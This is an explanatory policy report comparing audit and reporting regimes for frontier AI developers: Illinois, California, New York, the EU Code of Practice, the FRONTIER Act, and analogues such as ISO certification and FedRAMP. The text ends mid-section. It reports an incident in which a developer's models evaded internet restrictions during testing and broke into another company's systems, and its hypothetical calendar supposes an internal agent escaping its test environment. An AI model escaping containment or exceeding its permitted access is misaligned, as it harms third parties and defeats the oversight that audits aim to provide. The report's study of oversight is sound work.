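# Interim and Periodic Audits of Frontier AI Developers

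## What is an audit of a frontier AI developer, and what can happen between two of them?

In an audit of a frontier AI developer, an independent outside body examines how a company that builds the most capable AI models controls the dangers of its work. The auditor reads internal records, interviews staff and inspects non-public systems, then reports whether the company does what it has promised or what the law requires. Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which the governor signed in July 2026, will require the largest developers to commission an audit every year from 2028.

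Thorough audits are slow and expensive. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) estimates very loosely that an engagement of several months might cost $1 million or more. A company cannot be audited this way all the time, and it keeps training and releasing models after the auditors leave. Outsiders then depend on lighter, cheaper arrangements for information until the next full audit.

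### Developers and their safety frameworks

Brundage and colleagues define the frontier by capability, including any system whose general performance is no more than a year behind the best. Legislators use numerical thresholds instead. Illinois defines a frontier developer as one that trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. A "large" frontier developer is one that also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, counting its affiliates. Under the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill that has not become law, the "large" tier starts at $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI development spending over three years, and the "very large" tier starts at $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending. A heavily funded start-up with few customers could therefore count as large under the federal bill but not be subject to the Illinois audit.

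A safety framework is a developer's written set of rules for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk from its models. Illinois legislators count a risk as catastrophic if a model could contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident such as a cyberattack or the release of a biological weapon. A typical framework names the capabilities that would make a model dangerous, the tests that would reveal them, and the safeguards the company must have in place before it goes further. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) reports that twelve companies had published one by May 2025. Anyone can read these documents, but it is much harder to see whether staff follow them. Homewood and colleagues point out that this is hard even for board members and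 for employees in other parts of the company.

### Testing a model, verifying a claim, auditing an organisation

Most outside scrutiny so far has been model testing. Evaluators get access to a model, usually through an API (a connection for sending prompts and collecting answers), and measure what it can do, for example whether it can write working attack code.

Verifying a claim is a narrower job. A third party checks the accuracy of a specific company statement, such as a reported test score or the amount of computing power used in a training run. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes one method in which assessors re-run the developer's tests, most often where a result was surprising or close to a danger threshold.

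An audit of an organisation can include both of these, and it also covers people and procedures. These include who can approve a release, who responds when an alarm goes off at night, how well the company guards its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and what AI agents may do inside its network. Brundage and colleagues warn of "abstraction errors", in which an assessor examines one part and draws a conclusion about the whole. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2026 incident that shows the danger. During internal testing, OpenAI's models got around restrictions on internet access and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The weakness was in OpenAI's containment, and an evaluator sending prompts through an API would have learned little about that.

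### Compliance and adequacy

A compliance audit checks whether a developer follows its own framework or the law. In the process Homewood and colleagues describe, the reviewer lists the commitments in the framework and matches each with controls, which are concrete measures that are either in place or absent. For example, if a developer promises to keep a model's safety case (the argument that it is safe enough) accurate after release, the controls might be assigning two named employees to monitor it and reviewing threats every quarter. The reviewer then tests a random sample of controls and records any deviations.

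In an adequacy assessment, the auditor judges whether the framework and the safeguards are good enough to keep risk acceptable. A hypothetical developer, Northmoor, commits in its framework to giving every new model a multiple-choice test about dangerous pathogens, and it may release any model that scores below 90 percent. Staff run the test each time, log the score and wait for an executive's signature. A compliance auditor samples the records and correctly reports that everything is in order. But the score may not show whether the model could help someone make a weapon. The Frontier Model Forum raises the same doubt about tests of this type, which may instead measure general knowledge of microbiology. If so, Northmoor has followed its rules but knows almost nothing about the risk. A rival that promises six weeks of outside testing and stops after five has breached its framework, but it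 may well be safer than Northmoor.

The Illinois audits are compliance audits. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, says they confirm that companies comply with "their own standards". Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, objects that no law or proposal requires a developer's practices to be adequate, and that each of the three leading developers has walked back or worked around its own commitments in the past two years. The objection goes too far on proposals, because the U.S. House of Representatives bill includes both a yearly compliance audit and, for very large developers, a separate assessment of adequacy by an independent verification organization (IVO), a private body licensed by the government.

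It is hard to set a standard for judging whether a developer's mitigations are adequate. The House bill treats mitigation as acceptable when a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, so the assessor must estimate and compare two very uncertain quantities. Brundage and colleagues find no generally accepted audit criteria for frontier AI that are detailed enough to use. Compliance with a developer's own commitments is easier to check, but a developer audited only for compliance has a reason to commit to little.

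### Four ways to fill the gap

In a slow-changing industry, a factory that passed inspection last year probably has the same machines and hazards today, so the inspector's report is still accurate. Over the same year, an AI developer may have trained a new model, given its internal agents wider permissions and changed the safeguards on products already in use. Brundage and colleagues expect that a sound audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. Governance, safety culture and incident-handling procedures change more slowly, so an occasional deep examination may be enough for them. For everything else, a longer interval between audits allows a longer detection delay, which is the time between the start of a failure and its discovery by a reviewer.

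One remedy is a scheduled interim review. Outside reviewers return on an agreed date for a shorter or narrower look, perhaps to see whether the company has fixed the faults from the last full assessment and whether a sample of controls still works. Fixed dates reassure outsiders that scrutiny will continue, though Homewood and colleagues note that employees may change their habits around the time of a visit. Much depends on the evidence. The same authors sort it into four tiers:

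- structural, such as organisation charts and board minutes
- procedural, such as process documents and internal reports
- operational, such as staff interviews, messages and walkthroughs of a task
- technical, such as system logs, monitoring tools and the reviewer's own tests

Reviewers who see only the structural tier are unlikely to notice that daily practice has drifted away from policy.

The company's own report costs less and can come more often. Employees write it and send it to a regulator or publish it, usually without an outside check. The Illinois General Assembly, for example, wants large developers to send the state a summary of their assessments of risk from internal AI use every three months, or on another agreed schedule. Such reports contain only what their writers know and decide to include. Penalties for false statements may deter lying, but they don't reveal problems that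 nobody at the company has noticed.

An event-triggered review follows a change or an incident, such as a new model, a break-in or a rewritten framework, rather than a set date. A company's notice to a regulator that something has gone wrong is a report, and a review may or may not follow. After the Hugging Face incident, two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its agents had behaved. Charnock and colleagues report that the two groups could not query the model involved. Event-triggered reviews focus attention on moments of high risk, but problems can build up unseen in the quiet periods between them. Somebody also has to decide that a trigger has occurred. The company is often the first to know, and there is no consensus yet on how large a change must be to require a new review.

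Continuous observation can mean automated monitoring or embedded assessment. In automated monitoring, software compares a live system with the version the auditors examined and raises an alert when the two differ. In an embedded assessment, outside evaluators work inside the developer with access like an employee's. Charnock and colleagues propose making continuous embedded assessment the norm and treating periodic reviews as a stopgap.

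### An invented three-year calendar

Suppose Northmoor undergoes a full external assessment at the start of year 1 and the next at the start of year 4. The time between them might look like this.

| What and when | Who does the work | What they see | Who reads the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full external assessment, January to April of year 1 | An audit firm with specialist testers | All four tiers of evidence, including live systems | Board and regulator in full; the public with redactions |
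| Company's own report, every quarter | Northmoor's risk staff | Potentially everything, but they choose what to pass on | Regulator, in confidence |
| Continuous observation by software, all three years | The audit firm, through automated checks | Version and settings of the public model | The audit firm, as alerts |
| Interim review, January of years 2 and 3 | Two people from the audit firm, for three weeks | Documents, a few interviews, a sample of controls, progress on old findings | Board and regulator; the public gets a short summary |
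| Event-triggered review, September of year 2, after an internal agent escapes its test environment | Independent investigators | Logs and staff with a connection to the incident | Board and regulator; a public summary follows |
| Continuous observation by embedded evaluators, from November of year 2 | Two outside evaluators | Day-to-day monitoring of internal agents | Northmoor's head of safety at once; the board if a problem persists; the public every quarter |

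Suppose that in May of year 1, a month after the full assessment ends, an engineer turns off part of the logging for internal agents and forgets to turn it back on. The risk staff do not know, so their quarterly reports still describe the monitoring as designed. The automated checks miss the problem because they cover only the public model. In January of year 2, the interim reviewers read the monitoring policy and talk to the manager responsible for it, but the logging is not among the controls they sample. The investigators discover the missing logs in September of year 2, sixteen months after the mistake, when an agent's escape prompts them to look.

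Northmoor was under some form of scrutiny in each of those months, but frequent reviews help less if reviewers look in the wrong place. Another interim review of the same kind in July might also have missed the fault, whereas checking the logs once would probably have caught it.

### How often someone inspects the auditors

Inspectors may also visit Northmoor's audit firm to check its work. Developers generally choose and pay their auditors, so outsiders have reason to want the auditors checked too. In American accounting, this is the job of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Congress created after the scandals at Enron and other companies. Its inspectors examine how well an audit firm did its work, for example whether it gathered enough evidence for its opinion, but they do not audit the client again. Brundage and colleagues recommend a similar "auditor of auditors"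 for AI.

The House bill has some of this. An official in the Commerce Department would license and oversee the IVOs and could revoke their licences. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the head of Congress's audit office would also report every year on the market for IVOs and on their independence from the industry. That report would cover the market as a whole, so it would not be an audit of a developer or an inspection of a particular assessment.

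The word "annual" can therefore mislead. A regulator might inspect Northmoor's audit firm every year, perhaps picking other clients' files each time, while the firm fully assesses Northmoor only every third year. More frequent inspections could make the firm more careful, but Northmoor would still be assessed every three years. If nobody inspected the firm, it could assess Northmoor every year with no outside check on the quality of its work. A finding that audits improve when regulators inspect audit firms more often would be evidence about the quality of each audit, but it wouldn't show how long a developer should go between audits.

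## How often do laws and bills require outside scrutiny?

Illinois is so far the only American state that requires regular outside audits of frontier developers, and the first are not due until 2028. California and New York rely on documents that developers write themselves. The European Union's code of practice calls for outside testers mainly when a company releases a new model. The FRONTIER Act has the fullest timetable, but it is a U.S. House bill that Congress has not voted on.

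### Illinois: one audit a year from 2028

Tam notes in *United States: Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements* that the Illinois Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, a year before the audits begin. During that year, the state will depend on developers' own disclosures. Large developers must publish a safety framework and update it annually. They must also publish a transparency report before deploying a new or substantially modified model, report critical safety incidents, and send the state periodic summaries of risk from internal use.

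From 2028, an independent third party must also audit each large developer once a year. According to the Illinois General Assembly's summary, the Act sets rules for the auditor's access, the report, how long the company must keep it, and its publication. Publication matters because private citizens cannot sue under the Act and can only press the company to change or the state to seek penalties. The Act also protects employees who report violations in good faith, which could bring problems to light between audits.

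An Illinois bill requiring a yearly audit passed the state's House by 110 votes to 0 and its Senate by 52 to 5.

### California and New York: reports without audits

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has been in force since January 2026. Large developers must review their frameworks at least once a year. If they make a material change, they have 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it creates an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

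They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. The default interval is three months, but a developer can choose another reasonable schedule and inform the office in writing. The House bill has almost the same rule, but the government must agree to any change of schedule.

California's SB 53 does not require an audit. A developer must describe in its framework how it uses third parties to assess risks, and explain in its transparency reports how far third parties were involved. It could comply by describing a very small role. An earlier version of the bill would have required yearly independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement before the final vote. In 2024, the legislature passed a yearly audit requirement in SB 1047, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill.

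Two other California bills address who may audit AI, not how often audits must happen. The 2025 version of SB 813 would have let the state designate private organisations to certify AI developers. Certification would have been voluntary and would have given developers some protection in lawsuits. The 2025 version of AB 1405 would have created a state register of AI auditors and set rules for their conduct. These proposals could make it easier to find a qualified auditor, but neither would require a frontier developer to have an audit.

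Accounts conflict on whether New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, requires a yearly third-party audit. That duty seems to come from an earlier version of the bill and probably did not survive. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025, but *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), from the law firm Morrison Foerster, calls the Illinois Act of July 2026 the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. That could not be true if New York already had such a requirement. *New York RAISE Act* (2026), from the trade publication The Paypers, lists published safety frameworks and incident reports within 72 hours among the law's main duties. New York will therefore receive incident reports much sooner than California but, like California, will probably not require an outside audit.

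### The European Union: reviews that follow the model

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic" risks, meaning risks large enough to affect all of society. In July 2025, the European Commission published a Code of Practice that companies can sign to show that they comply. The timing of the Code's requirements depends more on the individual model than on a fixed calendar schedule.

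For every such model, a signatory writes a Model Report explaining why it considers the risks acceptable, and sends it to the Commission's AI Office. The signatory must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that this explanation no longer holds. For its most capable models, it must also send an update at least every six months, unless the model has not changed or the signatory will release a more capable one within a month. The signatory must assess its framework every 12 months, or sooner if it has reason to think the framework has become inadequate or staff are not following it.

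The company carries out all of these reviews itself. It uses independent outside evaluators when it tests a model for systemic risk, but can do without them if the model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process, or if the company searched early for qualified evaluators and could not find any. The second exception accounts for the scarcity of such evaluators, but it also means that a shortage leads to less scrutiny instead of a later release.

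The Code provides for outside evaluators to test models, not to audit the whole organisation. A company that released nothing new for a year might have no outside evaluation in that time, even if it gave its internal agents much wider permissions.

### The FRONTIER Act's yearly compliance audit

Under the U.S. House of Representatives bill, every large frontier developer would have to hire a third party each year to audit its compliance with its own framework. The first deadline would fall a year after enactment or 90 days after a company first qualifies as large, whichever is later. The auditor and the developer could not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee could not depend on the result. The auditor would need to have worked with specialists in frontier model safety but would not need a government licence.

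The developer must open all records, systems and staff that are reasonably necessary for the audit. It can insist that auditors read sensitive material on its premises, and it can restrict note-taking. The auditor then reports on four main things:

- whether the developer has substantially complied with its framework
- any material deviations, with the reasons for them
- how the developer could improve its compliance
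- the developer's internal controls, including whether the senior staff in charge of the framework have real authority

The developer has 30 days after receiving the report to publish a summary and a redacted copy.

The House bill requires a developer to hire an auditor every year but sets no deadline for finishing the audit, so reports can arrive more than a year apart. Suppose Northmoor, the invented developer from the calendar above, hires an auditor each January. The first auditor reports in April of the first year. The second, delayed by a long dispute over access, reports in November of the second year. Northmoor has met its obligation to hire, but outsiders have waited 19 months between reports. The Commerce Department would have some power to write rules for these reports and might be able to close the loophole that way.

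Between audits, the developer would send the government its own reports, including a summary of internal-use risk every three months and a report on any critical safety incident within 72 hours. The 72 hours begin when the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has happened, so a slow investigation would delay the report.

### Six-monthly adequacy reports for very large developers

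Very large developers would face both the yearly compliance audit and an "ongoing assessment" by a licensed IVO of whether their safeguards are adequate. The House bill requires the IVO to report at least every six months and lets it use its professional judgment to report more often, based on how severe the risks are and how fast they are changing. The IVO sends each report to the developer and the Commerce Department at the same time, so the developer cannot ask for changes before the government sees it. The report must describe any important restriction the developer placed on the IVO's access.

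A series of short deadlines follows. Suppose Northmoor counts as very large and receives a report on March 1.

1. By March 15, Northmoor must tell the IVO in writing what it has done, or intends to do, about the recommended corrections.
2. Within seven days of receiving that, so by March 22 at the latest, the IVO must give a signed opinion on whether those actions are adequate.
3. By March 31, Northmoor must send the Commerce Department a summary of the findings together with the IVO's opinion. It must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the original report by the same date.

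The IVO can judge a plan in seven days, but it will rarely have time to test whether a repair works. If Northmoor promises on March 15 to restore the missing logs for its internal agents, the IVO will mostly be assessing that promise. The next regular report, perhaps in September, may be the first to show whether the logs have been restored.

The Commerce Department's under secretary for AI security could order an extra assessment at any time for one of three purposes: to check an earlier finding, to see whether the developer has made the recommended corrections, or to follow up on a significant change in risk, for example after a critical safety incident. The last purpose is broad enough to cover major changes to a company's operations as well as new models.

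The IVO must also send a supplemental report if it decides that the safeguards are no longer good enough, that its recommended corrections would no longer work, or that something the developer told the government has become inaccurate or misleading. The IVO has seven days to report, the developer has seven days to respond, and the IVO has another seven to give its opinion of the response. The developer must send both the response and the opinion to the Commerce Department within 21 days of receiving the supplemental report.

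The first seven days run from the IVO's decision, not from the change itself, so this provision may do less than it appears to in keeping audit conclusions up to date. If Northmoor gives its agents wider permissions in April and the IVO learns of it in August, the IVO can report a week after its decision and still be on time. How long a change goes undetected will depend mostly on how closely the IVO monitors the company between reports.

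The House bill has little detail on that. Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026) describes it as embedding outside evaluators in frontier labs. The bill's text requires ongoing assessment and timely access "upon request". An IVO could meet these requirements by placing staff inside the company, or through regular calls and requests for documents. Each IVO would propose its own methods when applying for a licence.

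IVOs would have some reason to do more than the minimum. The Commerce Department must revoke an IVO's licence if models it verified turn out to have inadequate safeguards, unless the IVO had reported the problem and recommended good corrections that the developer failed to make. But the developer hires the IVO and may prefer one that asks fewer questions, which puts pressure on IVOs to do less.

If an IVO found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to the secretary of commerce within 72 hours. The secretary could then suspend or restrict the model, first with a provisional order of up to 45 days and then with renewable orders of up to 90 days.

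The Commerce Department would have 180 days after enactment to write its licensing rules. Very large developers would have to hire an IVO within a year of the first licence for an organisation with room for a client. If that licence came six months after the rules, developers would have until about two years after enactment to hire, and the first adequacy report might arrive half a year later. If no organisation qualified, the duty to hire one would not begin.

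### What changed between the June draft and the July bill

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, had published a discussion draft in June, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026). The draft would have required a licensed IVO to assess both compliance and adequacy in a single review every six months at each developer with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. The Commerce Department's AI centre could have required more frequent reviews where necessary. One clause mentions reviews "more frequently than once every 12 months", which does not fit the six-month cycle and is probably left over from an earlier version.

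In a release from Rep. Trahan's office, Daniel Parshall of the Canary Institute for AI Policy, a supporter of the July bill, praised it for "clocks tightened" since the draft. He is right about the reporting deadlines. The bill cuts the time developers have to report a critical safety incident from 15 days to 72 hours, and the time an IVO has to refer an imminent catastrophic risk from seven days to 72 hours. It also adds a three-month interval for reports on internal-use risk, for which the draft had a channel but no schedule.

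For some companies, the bill's audit requirements are clearly weaker than those in the U.S. House of Representatives draft. The bill cuts outside compliance checks from twice a year to once. It still requires an adequacy assessment every six months, but only for very large developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue over three years. A developer that earns $1 billion a year would have had two adequacy assessments annually under the House draft but would have none under the bill.

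The sponsors did widen the compliance audit in one respect by lowering the revenue threshold, which brings in heavily funded companies with few customers. They also removed the draft's expiry date, which would have ended its rules on frameworks and reporting after three years unless Congress renewed them.

### Where the bill stands

Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act as H.R. 9925 on July 23, 2026, with two more sponsors from each party. The U.S. House referred it to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science, Space, and Technology Committee. The bill will lapse if it has not passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, and the sponsors will probably have to introduce it again.

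Lawmakers are also rewriting the House bill. The July version would bar states from adding their own rules on how developers disclose risks, undergo outside audits and report incidents. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a critical commentary on the bill, notes that the sponsors' summary lists the California, New York and Illinois laws among those it would override. If Congress had passed that version, the Illinois audits might never have begun. On November 19 Trahan released a summary of an updated bill that would leave more protective state laws in place. The full text was not out as of November 29, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), so the audit intervals could still change.

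Democrats will control Congress from January. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) predicts that they will try to regulate AI, possibly with help from some Republicans. They may not choose this bill. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that Representative Ted Lieu, a member of the incoming Democratic leadership, is drafting a rival bill on testing, auditing and disclosure. President Trump prefers voluntary measures. In September he and the heads of several leading AI companies signed an accord that mentions internal and external auditors but does not require anyone to hire them.

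### One year under each regime

The table shows the least that a developer would have to do in a typical year once each regime is fully running.

| Regime | Outside examination | Company's regular reports | After a release, change or incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois Act, from 2028 | One compliance audit | Framework update; internal-use summaries every three months or as agreed | Transparency report for each new model; incident reports |
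| California, SB 53 | None | Framework review; internal-use summaries every three months or on the company's own schedule | Transparency report for each new model; incident reports within 15 days |
| New York, RAISE Act, from 2027 | None | Published framework | Incident reports within 72 hours |
| EU Code of Practice | Tests of new models, with exceptions | Framework assessment; Model Report updates every six months for the most capable models, with exceptions | New Model Report if the old one no longer holds; reports on serious incidents |
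| FRONTIER Act, large developer | One compliance audit | Framework review; four internal-use summaries | Transparency report for each new model; incident reports within 72 hours |
| FRONTIER Act, very large developer | One compliance audit and at least two adequacy reports | Framework review; four internal-use summaries | As for large developers, plus supplemental IVO reports and extra assessments on order |
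| June draft, revenue above $500 million | Two reviews of compliance and adequacy together | Framework review | Incident reports within 15 days; supplemental IVO reports; extra reviews on order |

### What outsiders may not examine even in an audit year

On paper, these laws and bills all require any compulsory audits to be no more than a year apart. None provides for multi-year certificates like those common in other industries. But California, New York and the EU do not require an audit of the whole organisation, so a developer could go many years without one.

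The answer also depends on whether a full assessment must cover adequacy as well as compliance. If it must, Illinois does not require one at any interval, and the FRONTIER Act does not require one for developers below the very large tier. Northmoor could pass a compliance audit every year while using a weak multiple-choice test about pathogens. An honest auditor might mention the weakness, but looking for it would not be part of the job.

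Outside auditors may also have no duty to check whether the company's reports to the government are complete. In the July House bill, the compliance auditor compares the company's conduct with its framework, not with the law as a whole. The auditor would not necessarily check that Northmoor had reported every incident or that its quarterly summaries matched the internal assessments behind them. The June draft was stronger on this point because the IVO would also have audited compliance with the reporting rules.

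The definition of catastrophic risk also covers very large-scale harm from a single incident, so an IVO would not have to consider a model that injured people a few at a time in thousands of separate cases. The House bill also excludes risks from the federal government's own lawful activities. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, co-wrote a paper in September warning that industry proposals for outside assessment mostly target catastrophic risk and may miss harms to civil rights, according to Broadband Breakfast.

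### Arguments about the intervals

Few of the bill's supporters or critics have said much about whether a year or six months is the right interval. They have mostly argued about which companies to cover, whether states may go further, and what should happen after an auditor finds a problem.

The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute wants mandatory audits for all frontier developers. Its director of U.S. policy, Nat Purser, told AP that oversight is getting harder as models become more powerful. If so, that supports auditing smaller developers as well as auditing more often, since some companies with less than $5 billion in revenue also have capable models.

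Cost is a fairly weak objection to frequent audits. A developer just above the FRONTIER Act's "large" threshold has average revenue of about $17 million a year and spends roughly $330 million a year on AI. If a thorough audit costs $1 million, which is a very loose estimate, a yearly audit would equal about 6 percent of the developer's revenue but only 0.3 percent of its AI spending. Time may be the harder limit. If a thorough assessment takes four months, two a year would keep auditors at the company for eight months, and there may not be enough qualified people to do that at every developer.

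On the other hand, Brundage and colleagues expect that a conclusion can become misleading within weeks, which makes even six months seem long. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors have partly accepted this, since they treat six months as a minimum frequency and add supplemental reports. Neither safeguard applies to large developers that don't count as very large. If an auditor's conclusion about one of them becomes outdated in February, nobody has to revisit it until the next yearly audit.

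Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that developed the IVO model and supports the bill, worries instead that the government may be unable to push companies to close gaps until a catastrophe is imminent. Bogen similarly argues that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools". Under the July bill, a very large developer must explain how it will respond to an IVO's recommendations, but the bill does not generally require it to carry them out. Regulators could add that requirement for some circumstances, since without it an IVO might report the same unrepaired fault every six months.

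Critics also worry about employees who notice something between audits. Americans for Responsible Innovation objects in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that whistleblowers have no way to report violations. This is slightly overstated, because members of the public, including employees, could report critical safety incidents to the Commerce Department in confidence. However, *Congress moves at tech pace* points out that the sponsors dropped the June draft's protection against retaliation. An engineer at Northmoor who knew about the missing logs could be the quickest to report them, but could lose their job for doing so.

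Industry groups have focused on the number of separate sets of rules. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, which represents technology companies, wants one national standard. If the updated FRONTIER Act passed and the Illinois Act survived, a large developer might need both a federal and a state compliance audit in the same year. The Illinois Act includes provisions on compatibility with some other regulatory regimes, which might allow one audit to satisfy both laws. Otherwise the developer could pay two auditors for compliance checks on the same framework and still have no outside assessment of whether the framework was any good.

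## How do other industries combine full audits with lighter ones?

Illinois will repeat the same kind of audit every year. Inspectors in older industries more often do a thorough examination every few years, with shorter checks in between. The table outlines five of these regimes.

| Regime | Full examination | Lighter checks in between | What can bring a fuller examination forward |
|---|---|---|---|
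| ISO management-system certificates | Every three years | Yearly surveillance audit | Serious faults, complaints, major changes |
| US government cloud services, traditional path | Every control within three years | Yearly assessment of core controls and some others; company report every three months | A move to another certification class |
| Cargo ships | Every five years | Yearly survey, with a deeper one around the middle | An accident, a major repair or a missed survey |
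| Medical devices in the EU | At least every five years | Yearly audit; at least one unannounced visit in five years | A substantial change to the device or the factory's quality system |
| US banks | Every 12 months, or 18 for small, sound banks | Financial report every quarter | A worse rating, an enforcement action or a change of owner |

### Management-system certificates

A management system is the set of policies, responsibilities and routines a company uses to control something such as product quality or pollution. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publishes standards for these systems, and private certification firms audit companies against them. The certification firms must follow their own standard, ISO/IEC 17021-1.

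IAS's *ISO/IEC 17021-1:2015 Section 9* (2021), a guide from an American body that supervises certification firms, describes the audit cycle. The initial audit has two stages. Auditors first read the company's documents to decide whether it is ready, then go on site to see whether the company's management system works. The certificate runs for three years, with surveillance audits in the first two and a recertification audit before it expires. The first surveillance audit must take place within 12 months of the decision to certify. According to European Accreditation (2019), certification firms may visit more often than the standard requires but not less often, and they may have to suspend a certificate if they miss a year's audit.

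A surveillance audit covers only part of the system. Auditors check whether the company has corrected earlier faults, how it has handled complaints, what has changed and whether a selection of its operations still follows the rules. The International Accreditation Forum's *Determination of Audit Time of Quality, Environmental, and Occupational Health & Safety* (2023) sets the time for each year's surveillance at about a third of the time for the initial audit. Recertification takes about two thirds of the time a new initial audit would need.

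A company whose initial audit took 12 days, and which has hardly changed since, would have about four days of surveillance audits in each of the next two years and about eight days of recertification in the third. That is about 16 days over three years, compared with 36 for three audits of the original length. Even the recertification, which counts as a full audit, is shorter than the first audit because the auditors build on what they already know. These shorter audits are justified only if most of that knowledge is still correct.

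Certification firms calculate audit time starting from the number of staff, and for quality and environmental systems IAF lets them reduce the time if a company is highly automated. Both rules would be awkward for an AI developer, because if Northmoor replaced half its engineers with AI agents, it might qualify for a shorter audit just as its internal risks were growing. Auditors of AI management systems need not use the same formula. They have a newer standard, ISO/IEC 42006, and iTeh Standards' *ISO/IEC 42006:2025* lists it as having its own annex on audit time.

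If an audit finds a serious fault, the certification firm may require another full or limited audit to confirm that it has been fixed. The firm can also make special visits at short notice after a complaint or a major change. For ordinary visits, the firm and the company agree on dates well in advance, and the company learns the auditors' names early enough to object to them.

### What an AI management certificate covers

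ISO/IEC 42001 applies this approach to AI. A company must assign responsibility for AI risks, assess how its systems affect people, keep records, audit itself and have senior managers review the results. EVS's *New international standard sets rules for auditing AI management systems* (2025) explains that ISO/IEC 42006 builds on ISO/IEC 17021-1 by adding requirements for firms that certify AI companies. The three-year cycle in ISO/IEC 17021-1 therefore also applies to AI certification.

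Several frontier developers hold such certificates. Anthropic announced one in January 2025. Amazon, Google and Microsoft have obtained certificates that cover named products, including Amazon's Bedrock service and Microsoft 365 Copilot. On the usual three-year cycle, Anthropic's certificate would come up for renewal around the start of 2028. A frontier developer may release several generations of models in that time.

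The company proposes the scope of its certificate, which might be a few commercial services or most of the organisation. Customers have to read the scope statement to learn whether an auditor has looked at the company's internal agents. Within that scope, auditors assess whether the management system can be expected to achieve the company's objectives, but the company sets many of those objectives. ISO/IEC 42001 has no threshold at which a model becomes too dangerous to release. It also does not require companies to test whether a model could help someone make a weapon, so Northmoor could earn a certificate despite its weak pathogen test.

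The certificate alone would not satisfy the Illinois audit requirement either. IAS notes that a management-system audit is not an audit of legal compliance. The certificate could still save an auditor time, for example by providing recent evidence that the company follows up on faults it finds.

### Cloud services for the US government

FedRAMP is the US government's programme for checking the security of cloud services before federal agencies use them. It published new rules in June 2026. Companies could adopt them from July, and they become compulsory for most existing certificate holders during 2027. Certificates come in four classes, from A, the lightest, to D.

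Under FedRAMP's *Independent Verification and Validation* (2026), an independent assessor must examine every service above Class A at least once a year. On the traditional path, Rev5, assessors work through a catalogue of security controls. Every yearly assessment must cover certain controls (29 for Class B and 101 for Class D), including account management, event logging and scans for known weaknesses. Assessors must cover the remaining controls at least once every three years, and have usually done so by testing a different selection each year. If a control fails, they must test it again in the next assessment.

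FedRAMP is moving away from rotation. It recommends that Rev5 assessors test every control each year. On its newer path, 20x, assessors must cover all the "Key Security Indicators" each year in Classes B to D. Automation probably makes this easier, since FedRAMP notes that many modern services can check most of their security measures automatically, without relying on samples.

Assessors must also examine the measures themselves, for instance by reading the underlying code, and may not rely on documents or screenshots alone. At Northmoor, the interim reviewers never looked at the logs for internal agents. If event logging had been on a compulsory yearly list and the reviewers had been required to inspect it directly, they would probably have found the gap after eight months instead of sixteen.

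Cloud companies send agencies a report every three months between assessments. FedRAMP's *Collaborative Continuous Monitoring* (2026) specifies its contents, which include changes to the service, weaknesses the company has decided to accept, and security incidents. A company with no incidents must attest to that. Companies in the higher classes must also hold a quarterly meeting with the agencies, though they choose which parts of the report to discuss.

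Companies also have to look for weaknesses continuously. Even for Class A, FedRAMP's *20x Class A Related Rules* (2026) recommends checking components every three months if they are likely to drift from their intended settings, and every six months if they are more stable. For groups of similar machines, it recommends testing a sample every 14 days. Brundage and colleagues similarly propose frequent checks on whatever changes quickly in AI.

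What happens after a change depends on its type, as FedRAMP's *Significant Change Notification* (2026) explains:

- A move to another certification class requires a new assessment.
- Before a "transformative" change, such as moving large amounts of federal data to a different data centre, the company must give notice 30 business days ahead and again 10 business days ahead. It should bring in an outside assessor if some security decisions need human judgment.
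- After an "adaptive" change, such as a large software update, the company has 10 business days to report it.
- Routine patches require no notice.

The company decides which type applies and records the decision for FedRAMP to inspect. Adding a model to an AI service that already has approval counts as adaptive, provided the change does not expose federal customers' data to new services. A company could therefore add a far more capable model and tell agencies two weeks later. This is reasonable in a programme for protecting government data, where the main concern is who can access it. But a much more capable model would be one of the best reasons for an auditor of catastrophic risk to return early.

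### Ship surveys

The Safety of Life at Sea Convention, an international treaty, requires regular surveys of merchant ships on international voyages. Governments usually delegate these surveys to classification societies, private bodies such as Lloyd's Register that also set technical rules for shipbuilding.

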